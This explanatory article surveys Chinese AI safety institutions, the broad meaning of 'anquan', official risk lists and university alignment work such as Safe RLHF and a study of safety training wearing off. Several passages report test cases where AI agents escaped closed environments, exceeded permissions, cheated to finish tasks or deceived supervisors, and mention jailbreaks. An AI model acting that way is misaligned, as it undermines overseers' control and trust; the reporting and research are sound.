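# AI safety institutions and research communities in China

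## Who works on AI safety in China, and how did the field begin?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most people who publish on it in China work in university laboratories, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. Others work at state-backed research institutes, official testing bodies, technology companies and a few independent organisations. Chinese institutions published ethical principles for AI in 2019, but steady research on the risks of the most capable systems began only around 2023.

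Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A model is slightly misaligned, for example, if it gives people pleasing but false answers because such answers scored well in training. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chinese developers release many of their best models this way, and they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

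Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese "AI safety" programme may deal with leaked data or banned content and have little to do with loss of control.

### The institutions

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, searched public sources for Chinese bodies that do the work of the British and American AI safety institutes, the government units that test advanced models. The five strongest candidates in their paper, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, are two state-backed laboratories, a standards committee, a ministry think tank and a governance institute at a university. IAPS was looking for government-linked bodies, so the list leaves out the university laboratories that write most of the papers. The table adds those laboratories, along with companies and independent groups.

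| Kind | Examples | Answers to | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratories | Groups at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities | The university and, above it, the education ministry | University budgets and state research grants |
| State-backed laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | City and central government | Public funds |
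| Governance institutes | Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | The host university | The host university |
| Standards and testing bodies | TC260; CAICT | The national standards administration and the internet regulator (TC260); the industry ministry (CAICT) | The state |
| Companies | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Ant Group | Their owners, and regulators for services they offer the public | Revenue and investors |
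| Independent groups | Concordia AI | Their own management, within strict rules on non-profit work | Paying clients and scarce donations |

In China, universities fill the role that non-profit organisations play in AI safety in the United States. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, found no Chinese equivalent of the small donor-funded groups that built much of the Western field. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes the Chinese researchers he met as professors on ordinary academic career paths. Universities give the work a stable institutional base, but a young researcher with an unfashionable idea about AI risk has to persuade a department or a grant committee because private donors are rare.

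Grants were small when the field was forming. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists a call for proposals from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, that included the foundation's first projects on value alignment. The call offered 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and two of its six research directions concerned safety. Another call offered 20 million yuan, and one of its eleven directions covered problems such as poisoned training data. If each call split its money equally among its directions, safety research would have received about 2.8 million yuan (a little under $400,000) from the two calls. Nobody has since published a comparable figure for the whole field.

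Both state-backed laboratories work on safety, but it is not the main purpose of either. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's main purpose, according to IAPS, is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, though it has also built widely used tests of model safety. BAAI also develops advanced models, and IAPS rates its efforts to bring Chinese and foreign scientists together more highly than its technical safety research.

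National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes China's AI safety standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank that also tests models. Companies could register their models for its first batch of 2026 assessments, with tests in June and July and certificates afterwards (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Much official testing has little to do with catastrophic risks. CAICT's "Fangsheng" platform checks for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", and a few of its items concern AI escaping human control. In July 2026 the authorities began building a new benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, named the problems as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present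 as fact.

These bodies are less separate than they look on paper. In March 2026 the TC260 working group that drafts China's AI safety standards held its first meeting. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, also directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the country's most productive safety laboratories. *AI Safety in China #26* lists the vice-chairs' home institutions as CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre CNCERT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for information security evaluation. Zhou therefore works beside officials whose training is in network security and policing.

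Companies do some safety research themselves. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had one of the leading safety groups in 2024, and Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that the company had set up a new safety department. Independent groups are the weakest part of the field. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) quotes the essayist Nick Corvino, who described them as having "basically no money".

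### The ministries and agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead AI regulator and also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must pass a security review and register the service, first with provincial officials and then nationally. According to The Cognitive Revolution, companies with finished chatbots could not launch them for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the rules. The first registrations, on 31 August 2023, included Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Zhipu AI's ChatGLM and ByteDance's Skylark. By March 2024, at least 117 products were registered. Companies now talk to the CAC weekly, and sometimes daily.

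The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) promotes the AI industry and supervises parts of it. CAICT belongs to the ministry. In April 2026, the ministry and nine other government bodies issued rules on ethics review, which *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers. The rules bind universities and research institutes as well as companies, so they apply to the laboratories that do most of the safety research.

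The Ministry of Science and Technology sets research policy and built the earlier system of ethics reviews. Its minister, Yin Hejun, has called AI the "largest variable" in the competition between national economies and written that "development is the greatest security", but he has also asked for equal emphasis on development and governance. According to Concordia AI's 2025 survey of the field, quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*, the CAC and the science ministry enforce rules in campaigns, and enforcement remains "selective and uneven".

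The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service, whose interest in AI began with espionage and propaganda. In September 2023 its minister said generative AI was frequently used in "cognitive and public opinion warfare", and that November the ministry warned on social media of data theft, cyberattacks and poisoned training data. Cyberattacks by capable models are generally considered a frontier risk, but propaganda mostly is not.

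### From ethics principles to a presidential speech

Some Chinese scientists were writing about extreme risks from AI well before chatbots made the subject popular and before it drew government attention. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two members of a committee that advises the government on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). They drew on Western alignment literature, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

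- **May and June 2019.** BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles, which already encouraged research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. An expert committee under the science ministry followed with eight national principles, one of them that AI be "safe and controllable".
- **July 2023.** The CAC and other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, after softening a first draft to which industry had objected.
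- **October 2023.** China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative. The same month senior Chinese and Western scientists met for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
- **November 2023.** China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit. Wu Zhaohui, then vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening about keeping AI under human control.
- **February 2024.** TC260 finalised its first standard on generative AI security. The text mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as long-term risks, but attached no concrete measures to them.
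- **February 2025.** Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.
- **July 2025.** Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference, and the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- **July 2026.** Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the same conference, his first appearance there.

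At the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai each July, companies show products, officials announce policy, and researchers hold their own forums around the main programme. WAIC did not have a plenary on AI safety until 2025, when CnAISDA hosted the first, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's event.

Xi's speech drew the whole industry's attention to the risk of losing control of AI. He said that safeguards against it must improve faster and called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems to "keep AI under human control". Premier Li had spoken of "red lines" for AI as early as January 2024, but Xi has more authority than any other Chinese leader. How officials will act on the speech is less clear. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, thought it could lead either to more technical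 safety research or to tighter control of the industry.

### How large is the field?

The usual figures on the field's size come from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that maintains a database of Chinese frontier safety papers. Its 2026 *State of AI Safety in China*, by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, appeared on 14 July and covers the year to June. EconoTimes reports that the count reached 57 papers in April 2026, up nearly 60 per cent from around 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

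Such numbers depend on which papers are counted, and Concordia AI set out its rules in detail in the 2024 *State of AI Safety in China*. A paper or preprint qualified if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and if it studied frontier models, defined as large general-purpose models and AI built for scientific research. The rules excluded work on military AI and on protecting data and model weights from theft. Alignment was the largest category, but the database also included work on resistance to attacks, tests for dangerous capabilities, deepfake detection and the watermarking of AI-written text. The monthly totals therefore cover more than research on catastrophic risks, since a paper on watermarking counts the same as one on models that deceive their testers.

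The database's inclusion rules can also make a research area look smaller than it is. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, made up a small share of the 2024 database. Concordia AI said this was partly because it had excluded small models, which much interpretability research uses.

To find the key groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers who guide a project are usually listed. A group qualified if at least one of its members was listed there on three or more frontier safety papers. The number of groups fell from 13 in the first edition of October 2023 to 11 in 2024, even though the number of papers had risen steeply, because the standard was stricter. Five groups dropped out because they lacked recent papers, two at Tsinghua were merged into one entry, and four joined. Some groups were only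 loosely Chinese, since ByteDance's entry rested on work by researchers in the United States and another group belonged to Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia.

The rise from 11 groups to 28 in two years is not a reliable measure of the field's growth, because Concordia AI changed its bar for inclusion between its first two editions. Even a fixed bar would get easier to clear as output grows, since three papers is a much smaller share of the total when dozens appear every month. The paper counts are also hard to compare. The 2024 edition gave an average of nearly 15 a month over half a year, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months, while the figures of 36 and 57 are for particular months. The Cognitive Revolution, using Concordia AI's current database, puts 2023 output at only a couple of papers a month. Either that describes the first months of the year or Concordia AI has since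 recounted. Output clearly grew, since it rose within each edition's own figures, but these counts don't support a precise growth rate from 2023 to 2026.

Paper counts are also a poor guide to how many people do this work full-time or how much money they have. A professor's laboratory that mainly improves model performance but has added a safety project can qualify as a key group as easily as a team that works only on safety. The database also includes papers whether or not any developer uses their methods.

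## What does the Chinese word for safety cover?

English speakers who work on AI usually distinguish safety, which is about the harm a system does through its own faults or behaviour, from security, which is about people who attack it, steal from it or turn it against others. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so Chinese writers need extra words to make the distinction. *Anquan* is also the second half of *guojia anquan*, national security. Translators have to pick an English word each time, and their choice can mislead foreign readers about what a policy is about.

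In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping used *anquan* to talk about both machines that people can control and rivalry between states. He asked for AI to be *anquan kekong*, where *kekong* means controllable. Fudan University's English version of a People's Daily article (2026) translates this as "secure and controllable", while the usual English translation of the 2019 national principles has "safe and controllable". An AI researcher will take "safe" as a demand about how models behave, but "secure" could just as well concern hackers or foreign suppliers. According to Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), Xi also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI and put their own *anquan* above everyone else's.

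Official translators switch between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, even within a single list. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", then for action against "AI safety risks", then for the protection of national sovereignty and security. The Chinese text uses *anquan* in all three places. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, noted that Chinese AI companies used both words in English, promising "AI safety and security", when they signed a set of *anquan* commitments in December 2024. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, prefers a slash, as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, his ChinAI translation of a paper by the testing body CAICT.

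Context often settles the meaning of *anquan*. In 2024 a major Party decision called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. An analyst whom the China Media Project interviewed took this to mean public safety, not the policing of online content, because the call came in a section on public security and public safety. A suffix can also help. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023) uses *anquanxing*, where the suffix *-xing* marks a property that a technology can have, and lists it with reliability, controllability and fairness. A few lines earlier, it uses plain *anquan* for relations among countries.

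### How far the word stretches

The term was already broad before the current AI boom, so officials had a long list of security concerns to draw on when they turned to AI. Since 2014, Chinese policy has followed a "holistic" view of national security, in which the term covers much more than armies and borders. In a Wenhui Daily discussion (2024), the scholar Hui Zhibin explained that network and data security had spread into political, territorial, military, economic, cultural and social life, and he spoke of "network ideological security" and "network cultural security" as a matter of course.

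In AI policy, *anquan* now covers at least eight kinds of problem. Political security means protecting the Communist Party's rule, and content security means keeping banned material out of what models produce. Data and network security deals with leaks, spying and hacking. Harm to users includes biased decisions and emotional dependence on chatbots. Social stability includes rumours, unemployment and changing attitudes to having children. Reliance on foreign chips and software counts as an *anquan* problem because another government can cut off the supply. The last two are AI helping people make weapons and humans losing control of AI. Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the second version of the TC260 framework, from 2025, covers problems ranging from AI that competes with humanity for control to the electricity and water that data centres use.

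### Development and security together

Chinese officials rarely mention *anquan* in AI without mentioning development. The standard formula is that the country must "coordinate development and security" or give the two equal weight. Chen Yixin (2026), the minister of state security, calls this coordination a major principle of Party rule. His essay, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, appeared in April in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. The Party leadership has also made this coordination a binding principle of the current five-year plan, so it applies to the whole economy, not just AI.

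Xi says AI should be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. Yao, a Fudan University scholar writing for English readers in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, uses the phrase "two hands, both strong" and warns that risks could get out of hand if innovation runs ahead of governance, while bad governance could stifle innovation. The wording in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, has varied a little during 2026. The title of its June article, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), describes "high-level" *anquan* as escorting AI's development, as a warship escorts a convoy. On 1 December, the newspaper's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) described being safe and controllable as "increasingly" an important precondition of good development.

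In this scheme, security and growth are each supposed to produce the other. People and firms adopt AI more readily if they trust it, so security helps growth. A country with its own strong AI industry is harder to spy on or cut off, so growth helps security. The science minister's remark that development is "the greatest security" is an extreme version of the second argument. A Western proposal to hold back models until safety research catches up is based on the assumption that faster development makes AI less safe. Someone who starts from the Chinese formula can reply that slowing down would make China less secure.

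The formula has no rule for cases where the two goals conflict, so officials who want quite different things can all invoke it. Hu Naying, a safety official at CAICT, used it in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) to argue for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, but a minister who wants faster growth can quote the same words. The measures an official proposes alongside the formula are much better evidence of their priorities than the formula itself.

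### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin published a second essay on 13 September 2026, this time entirely about AI, in a magazine of the CAC. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates its opening, where Chen describes innovation as the driving force of AI policy and security as the "baseline requirement". He then sets out six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives in this order:

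1. **Political security.** More than 500 million people in China use AI products. Hostile forces can use fake video, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and so threaten the political system and its ideology.
2. **Cyberattacks.** Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that finding software flaws has become an industrial process. He fears for China's critical infrastructure.
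3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spies use AI to gather data, and Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products. Open-source AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, can let outsiders take over the device.
4. **Unequal technology.** Some countries use export controls, industry standards and closed systems to hold others back.
5. **Strain on social governance.** Opaque algorithms and tampered data may worsen bias, nobody is clearly responsible for automated decisions, and the law lags behind.
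6. **Warfare.** AI is moving from a supporting part on the battlefield to a key one, and Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The list does not include loss of control. Thorbecke (2026) points out in a newspaper column, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, that Chen does not mention human extinction either. As summarised in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen's remedies for the risks he does list include stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and new laws. He also calls for more research on chips and basic software, which would speed up Chinese AI.

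The essay gives the view of an intelligence chief rather than China's definition of AI safety, and five of Chen's six risks involve foreign rivals or enemies in some way. Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the CAC, had given the press a rather different list, which appears in Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang's first risk was the technical weakness of the models: nobody can fully explain their reasoning, and a tiny change in the input can produce a wrong answer. The second was leaps in capability and the "extreme" risk of losing control. Wang cited recent cases in which AI agents under test had got out of their closed environments and attacked real systems outside. The third risk was high-powered agents, the fourth was misuse, and the fifth was the "technological hegemony" of certain countries.

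A typical Western scheme divides AI harms into accidents, misuse and loss of control. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a medical system recommends the wrong dose. Misuse is harm that a person intends and a model makes easier. Loss of control is harm that comes from the system's own aims. The table compares both Chinese lists with this scheme.

| Risk | Usual Western heading | Place in Chen's list | Place in Wang's list |
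|---|---|---|---|
| Political rumours and banned content | Misuse, if someone runs a disinformation campaign; political criticism is not a risk | First | Fourth |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | Second | Second and third |
| Espionage and data leaks | Usually a matter for information security | Third | Third |
| Foreign export controls | None | Fourth | Fifth |
| Opaque or biased decisions | Accidents | Fifth | First |
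| AI in warfare | Often a separate debate | Sixth | Not listed |
| Dangerous biology | Misuse | Not listed | Fourth, as a question of research ethics |
| Job losses | Usually a separate debate | Not listed | Fourth |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Not listed | Second |

The Western headings group harms by their cause (a fault, a malicious person or the system's own aims), while Chen groups them by what is under threat (the regime, the networks, state secrets, industry, society or the armed forces). If an AI agent broke out of a test and entered a power company's computers, a Western researcher would file that under loss of control. In Chen's list it would most naturally count as a cyber threat to infrastructure, whoever or whatever started it. The missing category may therefore reflect how a security ministry sorts its work, as well as how much the minister worries.

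### Three readings of the difference

Observers disagree about what this means for people outside China. One way to compare their views is to consider a hypothetical Chinese chatbot that refuses to discuss Taiwan's politics but will help a user write code to break into a hospital's network.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026), who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank concerned with technological competition, argues that Americans are looking for the wrong debate in China. The American dispute, Lee writes, is between safety and speed, or how fast developers should improve models they can't yet fully test. In China it is mostly between control and speed. The Party's immediate worry is that the spread of AI will weaken its command of information, data and social order. Speed in China means quick adoption as much as quick invention, and a government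 programme aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

The best evidence for Lee's view is who holds power. The state security ministry and the CAC favour control, while the economic planners and the industry ministry favour speed. Lee admits that the two camps overlap, since the industry ministry also helped issue rules on labelling AI content. People who worry mainly about frontier risks have much less authority than either camp. A developer's most pressing fear is that a politically sensitive answer will endanger its business. Reporting from Beijing is consistent with this. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that the official answer to a rogue AI might be to shut it down, cut the internet and detain those responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for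 the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise describes policymakers who see AI as powerful but governable.

On Lee's account, the invented chatbot has passed the test that matters soonest to its developer. Its help with hacking would still be unacceptable to Beijing, because an attack on a Chinese hospital would also be a failure of control, and cyberattacks are second on Chen's list. Lee's reading is better at predicting which fault will get a company into trouble first than at describing what Chinese officials think about. Wang put loss of control second out of five, and Hu warned of a gap between what AI can do and the limits on it, which is close to the American argument. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November, after Lee wrote, the editors of *Qiushi* published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Public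 debate is also a poor guide to private opinion. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet to "control, not consent".

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, is more critical. He wrote in July 2025 that important parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". He was referring to the generative AI standards that the CAC released that March. Under these standards, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month and guard against 31 risks. Some of these risks would be familiar in any country, but violations of "core socialist values" are listed first. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body involved in drafting the standards, treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible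 form of terrorism.

Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 recommended none and praised the government's cultural work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but added official ones and a line about national unity. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process". Colville argues that because some Western writers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk, a model can meet the official standard partly by doing what those writers fear.

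By this reasoning, the invented chatbot fails both when it refuses and when it helps. A Western test for catastrophic misuse alone would catch only the second failure, and a set of political questions would count the refusal as a success. Colville has good evidence that official safety includes censorship, but less for his suggestion that the companies' December 2024 commitments also put politics first. He relies on ten of the 17 signatories having contributed to the CAC standards, but a company can help write censorship rules and still mean what it promises about dangerous capabilities. His trial was small and did not cover hacking or weapons, so it cannot show whether political control replaces other safety work or exists alongside it.

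Others think the technical worries are similar enough for the two sides to work together whatever they think of censorship. Sheehan (2024) said early on, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, that Beijing had made safety a higher priority, though he added that it was still tied to geopolitical competition. Hu's October 2026 article is stronger evidence because it goes into detail. CAICT repeated some of the tests in which foreign models had misbehaved, and under certain conditions several frontier models went beyond their permissions and attacked real systems. Hu distinguishes between models that cheat to finish a task, models that recognise a risk and carry on, and models that deceive their supervisors. Hu cautions that the results do not show that AI is generally out of control or that it has intentions as people do.

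Hu's advice would look ordinary in London or San Francisco. Hu says that a line in a prompt that forbids internet access is no substitute for cutting the connection, and that testers should examine a model again after a major update or when it gains new tools. Hu also proposes joint testing with other countries and work to make standards compatible. Chinese specialists follow foreign research. The CAICT paper that Ding translated, written partly by people from the police ministry, cites German work on tricking models into breaking their rules and lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese media coverage of four prominent Western essays and found the summaries credible and urgent, although the coverage often left out Party control and competition with the United States.

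Using the same terms for safety does not guarantee shared testing, however. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions on whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. Ding found that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination. Wang's list also poses a political obstacle, because its examples of "technological hegemony" include false test reports on large models that smear other countries' technology. A foreign laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model could therefore be treated as an *anquan* problem itself.

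Chinese and Western testers could agree that the invented chatbot's help with breaking into a hospital is a fault, and they could measure it without settling whether its refusal to discuss Taiwan is also a fault. They could share the method more easily than the results, since a list of the attacks a model can carry out is useful to intelligence services on both sides.

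## How do university researchers try to align models?

Most alignment researchers at Chinese universities work on the training needed to correct dangerous behavior that tests reveal, such as a chatbot helping someone break into a hospital's network. They want a model to give useful answers and refuse dangerous requests, and to keep doing so after other people have trained it further, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

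### The Peking and Tsinghua groups

The best-known group is centered on Yaodong Yang at Peking University. Its main training method comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). The version presented at a machine-learning conference (Dai and colleagues, 2024) lists most of the researchers at the university's Center for AI Safety and Governance, and none at companies or state laboratories. For outside help, they started from a model Meta had released and used a local data company to recruit the people who judged the model's answers.

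Several groups at Tsinghua University work on similar problems. Minlie Huang co-wrote a safety assessment of Chinese language models, and Yang's group took some of its first training questions from that work. Huang also co-wrote a 2024 paper on "safe unlearning", a proposal to remove harmful knowledge from a model as a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Yinpeng Dong works at Tsinghua's College of AI and also belongs to the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. State research grants support his recent work. He co-wrote STAIR and RealSafe-R1, two 2025 papers cited in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025). Both deal with safety training that uses a model's reasoning or tries to preserve it, and RealSafe-R1 applies this to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

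### Safe RLHF: training with a limit on harm

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and scores each answer, and the chatbot then trains to earn higher scores. It is hard to judge which answer is better when a clear and complete one explains how to hurt somebody. If one person favors that answer for its completeness and another marks it down as dangerous, the reward model learns from a mixture of both judgments.

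Dai and colleagues had annotators check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and child abuse, and label the pair safe only if it was clear of all 14. The annotators then ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

The reward model is trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model is trained on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones, with zero as the boundary. Rankings alone would not set that boundary, since the worse of two answers may still be safe.

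Ideally no answer would ever have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues put a limit on the average instead:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

Here θ stands for the chatbot's parameters, J_R is the average reward, and J_C is the average cost plus a constant, *d*. If *d* is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty:

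$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \left[ -J_R(\theta) + \lambda \, J_C(\theta) \right]$$

The multiplier λ works as a price on harm. Training alternates between improving the chatbot at the current price and adjusting the price by this rule, in which α controls the speed:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \, \lambda_k \, J_C(\theta_k)$$

When the average cost is above the limit, J_C is positive and λ rises. λ falls when the average cost is well below the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight.

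This example uses invented scores with the settings from the second round of the experiment (*d* = 3, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 0.5). Suppose a risky question has two possible answers. The detailed answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and the cautious answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Training favours the answer with the higher value of reward minus λ times cost. Suppose also that the chatbot's average cost over all questions is 0 for three updates, which exceeds the limit by 3, and then drops to −4.

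| Update | Average cost | J_C | New λ | Detailed answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.500 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0 | +3 | 0.531 | 2.88 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 0 | +3 | 0.566 | 2.74 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 | 0.606 | 2.58 | 2.61 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 | 0.591 | 2.64 | 2.59 |

By the third update, the cautious answer has become more likely than the detailed one. Once the average cost is below the limit, the penalty falls and the two answers become almost equally likely again. Real training is more gradual because it shifts the probabilities of many answers by small amounts.

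Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, and trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. From the second round on, researchers looked for questions that drew harmful answers from the latest version and added those questions to the training set. On the team's evaluation questions, annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's.

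The chatbot also became more useful. Human judges compared the models' answers in pairs, and Dai and colleagues turned the results into Elo scores, which are also used in chess. Beaver-v3 scored about 364 points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 89 per cent of comparisons with Alpaca on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and its judgements gave gains of 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

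Annotators seem to have found it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, but only 61.65 per cent when they had to give a single overall preference. Letting the weight on harm change during training helped as well. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF.

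These are good results for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, though the team wrote many of the test questions itself and tested only single questions, not longer conversations. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds also misjudged whether test answers were safe about 14 per cent of the time.

The bigger weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost, which can hide a very harmful answer. A chatbot that gives 99 answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 50 has an average of −3.46, which is within a limit of −3, even if the one bad answer is a catastrophe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on Safe RLHF, points out that the method also has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. Later researchers have kept the basic idea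 and tried to improve it. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) removes the separately trained reward model and adds proofs that the procedure converges. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the limit to every version of the model that runs during training. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text.

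The method works the same way whatever the annotators count as harm. One of the 14 categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", so the method could teach a chatbot to refuse a question about Taiwan's politics as well as a request for help attacking a hospital.

### Why safety training wears off

A model that rarely gives harmful answers when training ends may give more of them after someone trains it again. Yang's group studied this problem in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which won a best-paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. The researchers argued that models are "elastic", meaning that after further training they tend to move back towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

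The argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely words can have short codes. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a word with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training a model to predict text therefore amounts to training it to compress text. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a compressor of limited size that has to handle a huge pre-training collection and a much smaller alignment collection. When someone adds a little new data, compression of both gets worse. It worsens faster for the small collection, which contributes less to the total. Their theorem puts this as

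$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left( k \, \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} \right)$$

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pre-training and alignment data, *l* is the amount of new data relative to the alignment data, and *k* is how many times larger the pre-training collection is. If it is 10,000 times larger, the model loses its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast, give or take a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pull on them and the stiff one, the pre-training data, hardly stretches.

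The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It treats all the data as one mixture, but developers train on one collection after another, and the latest data may have an outsized effect. It also assumes that every collection follows the same kind of heavy-tailed statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. The experiments are therefore important as evidence separate from the theorem.

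Ji and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning is easier to reverse than to continue. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. The second, backward direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered general instructions, truthfulness and safety. Some of the gaps were tiny, the smallest being 0.1719 against 0.1721. Lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions' answers were more predictable, so this is only moderate evidence that fine-tuned models tend to return towards their pre-trained state.

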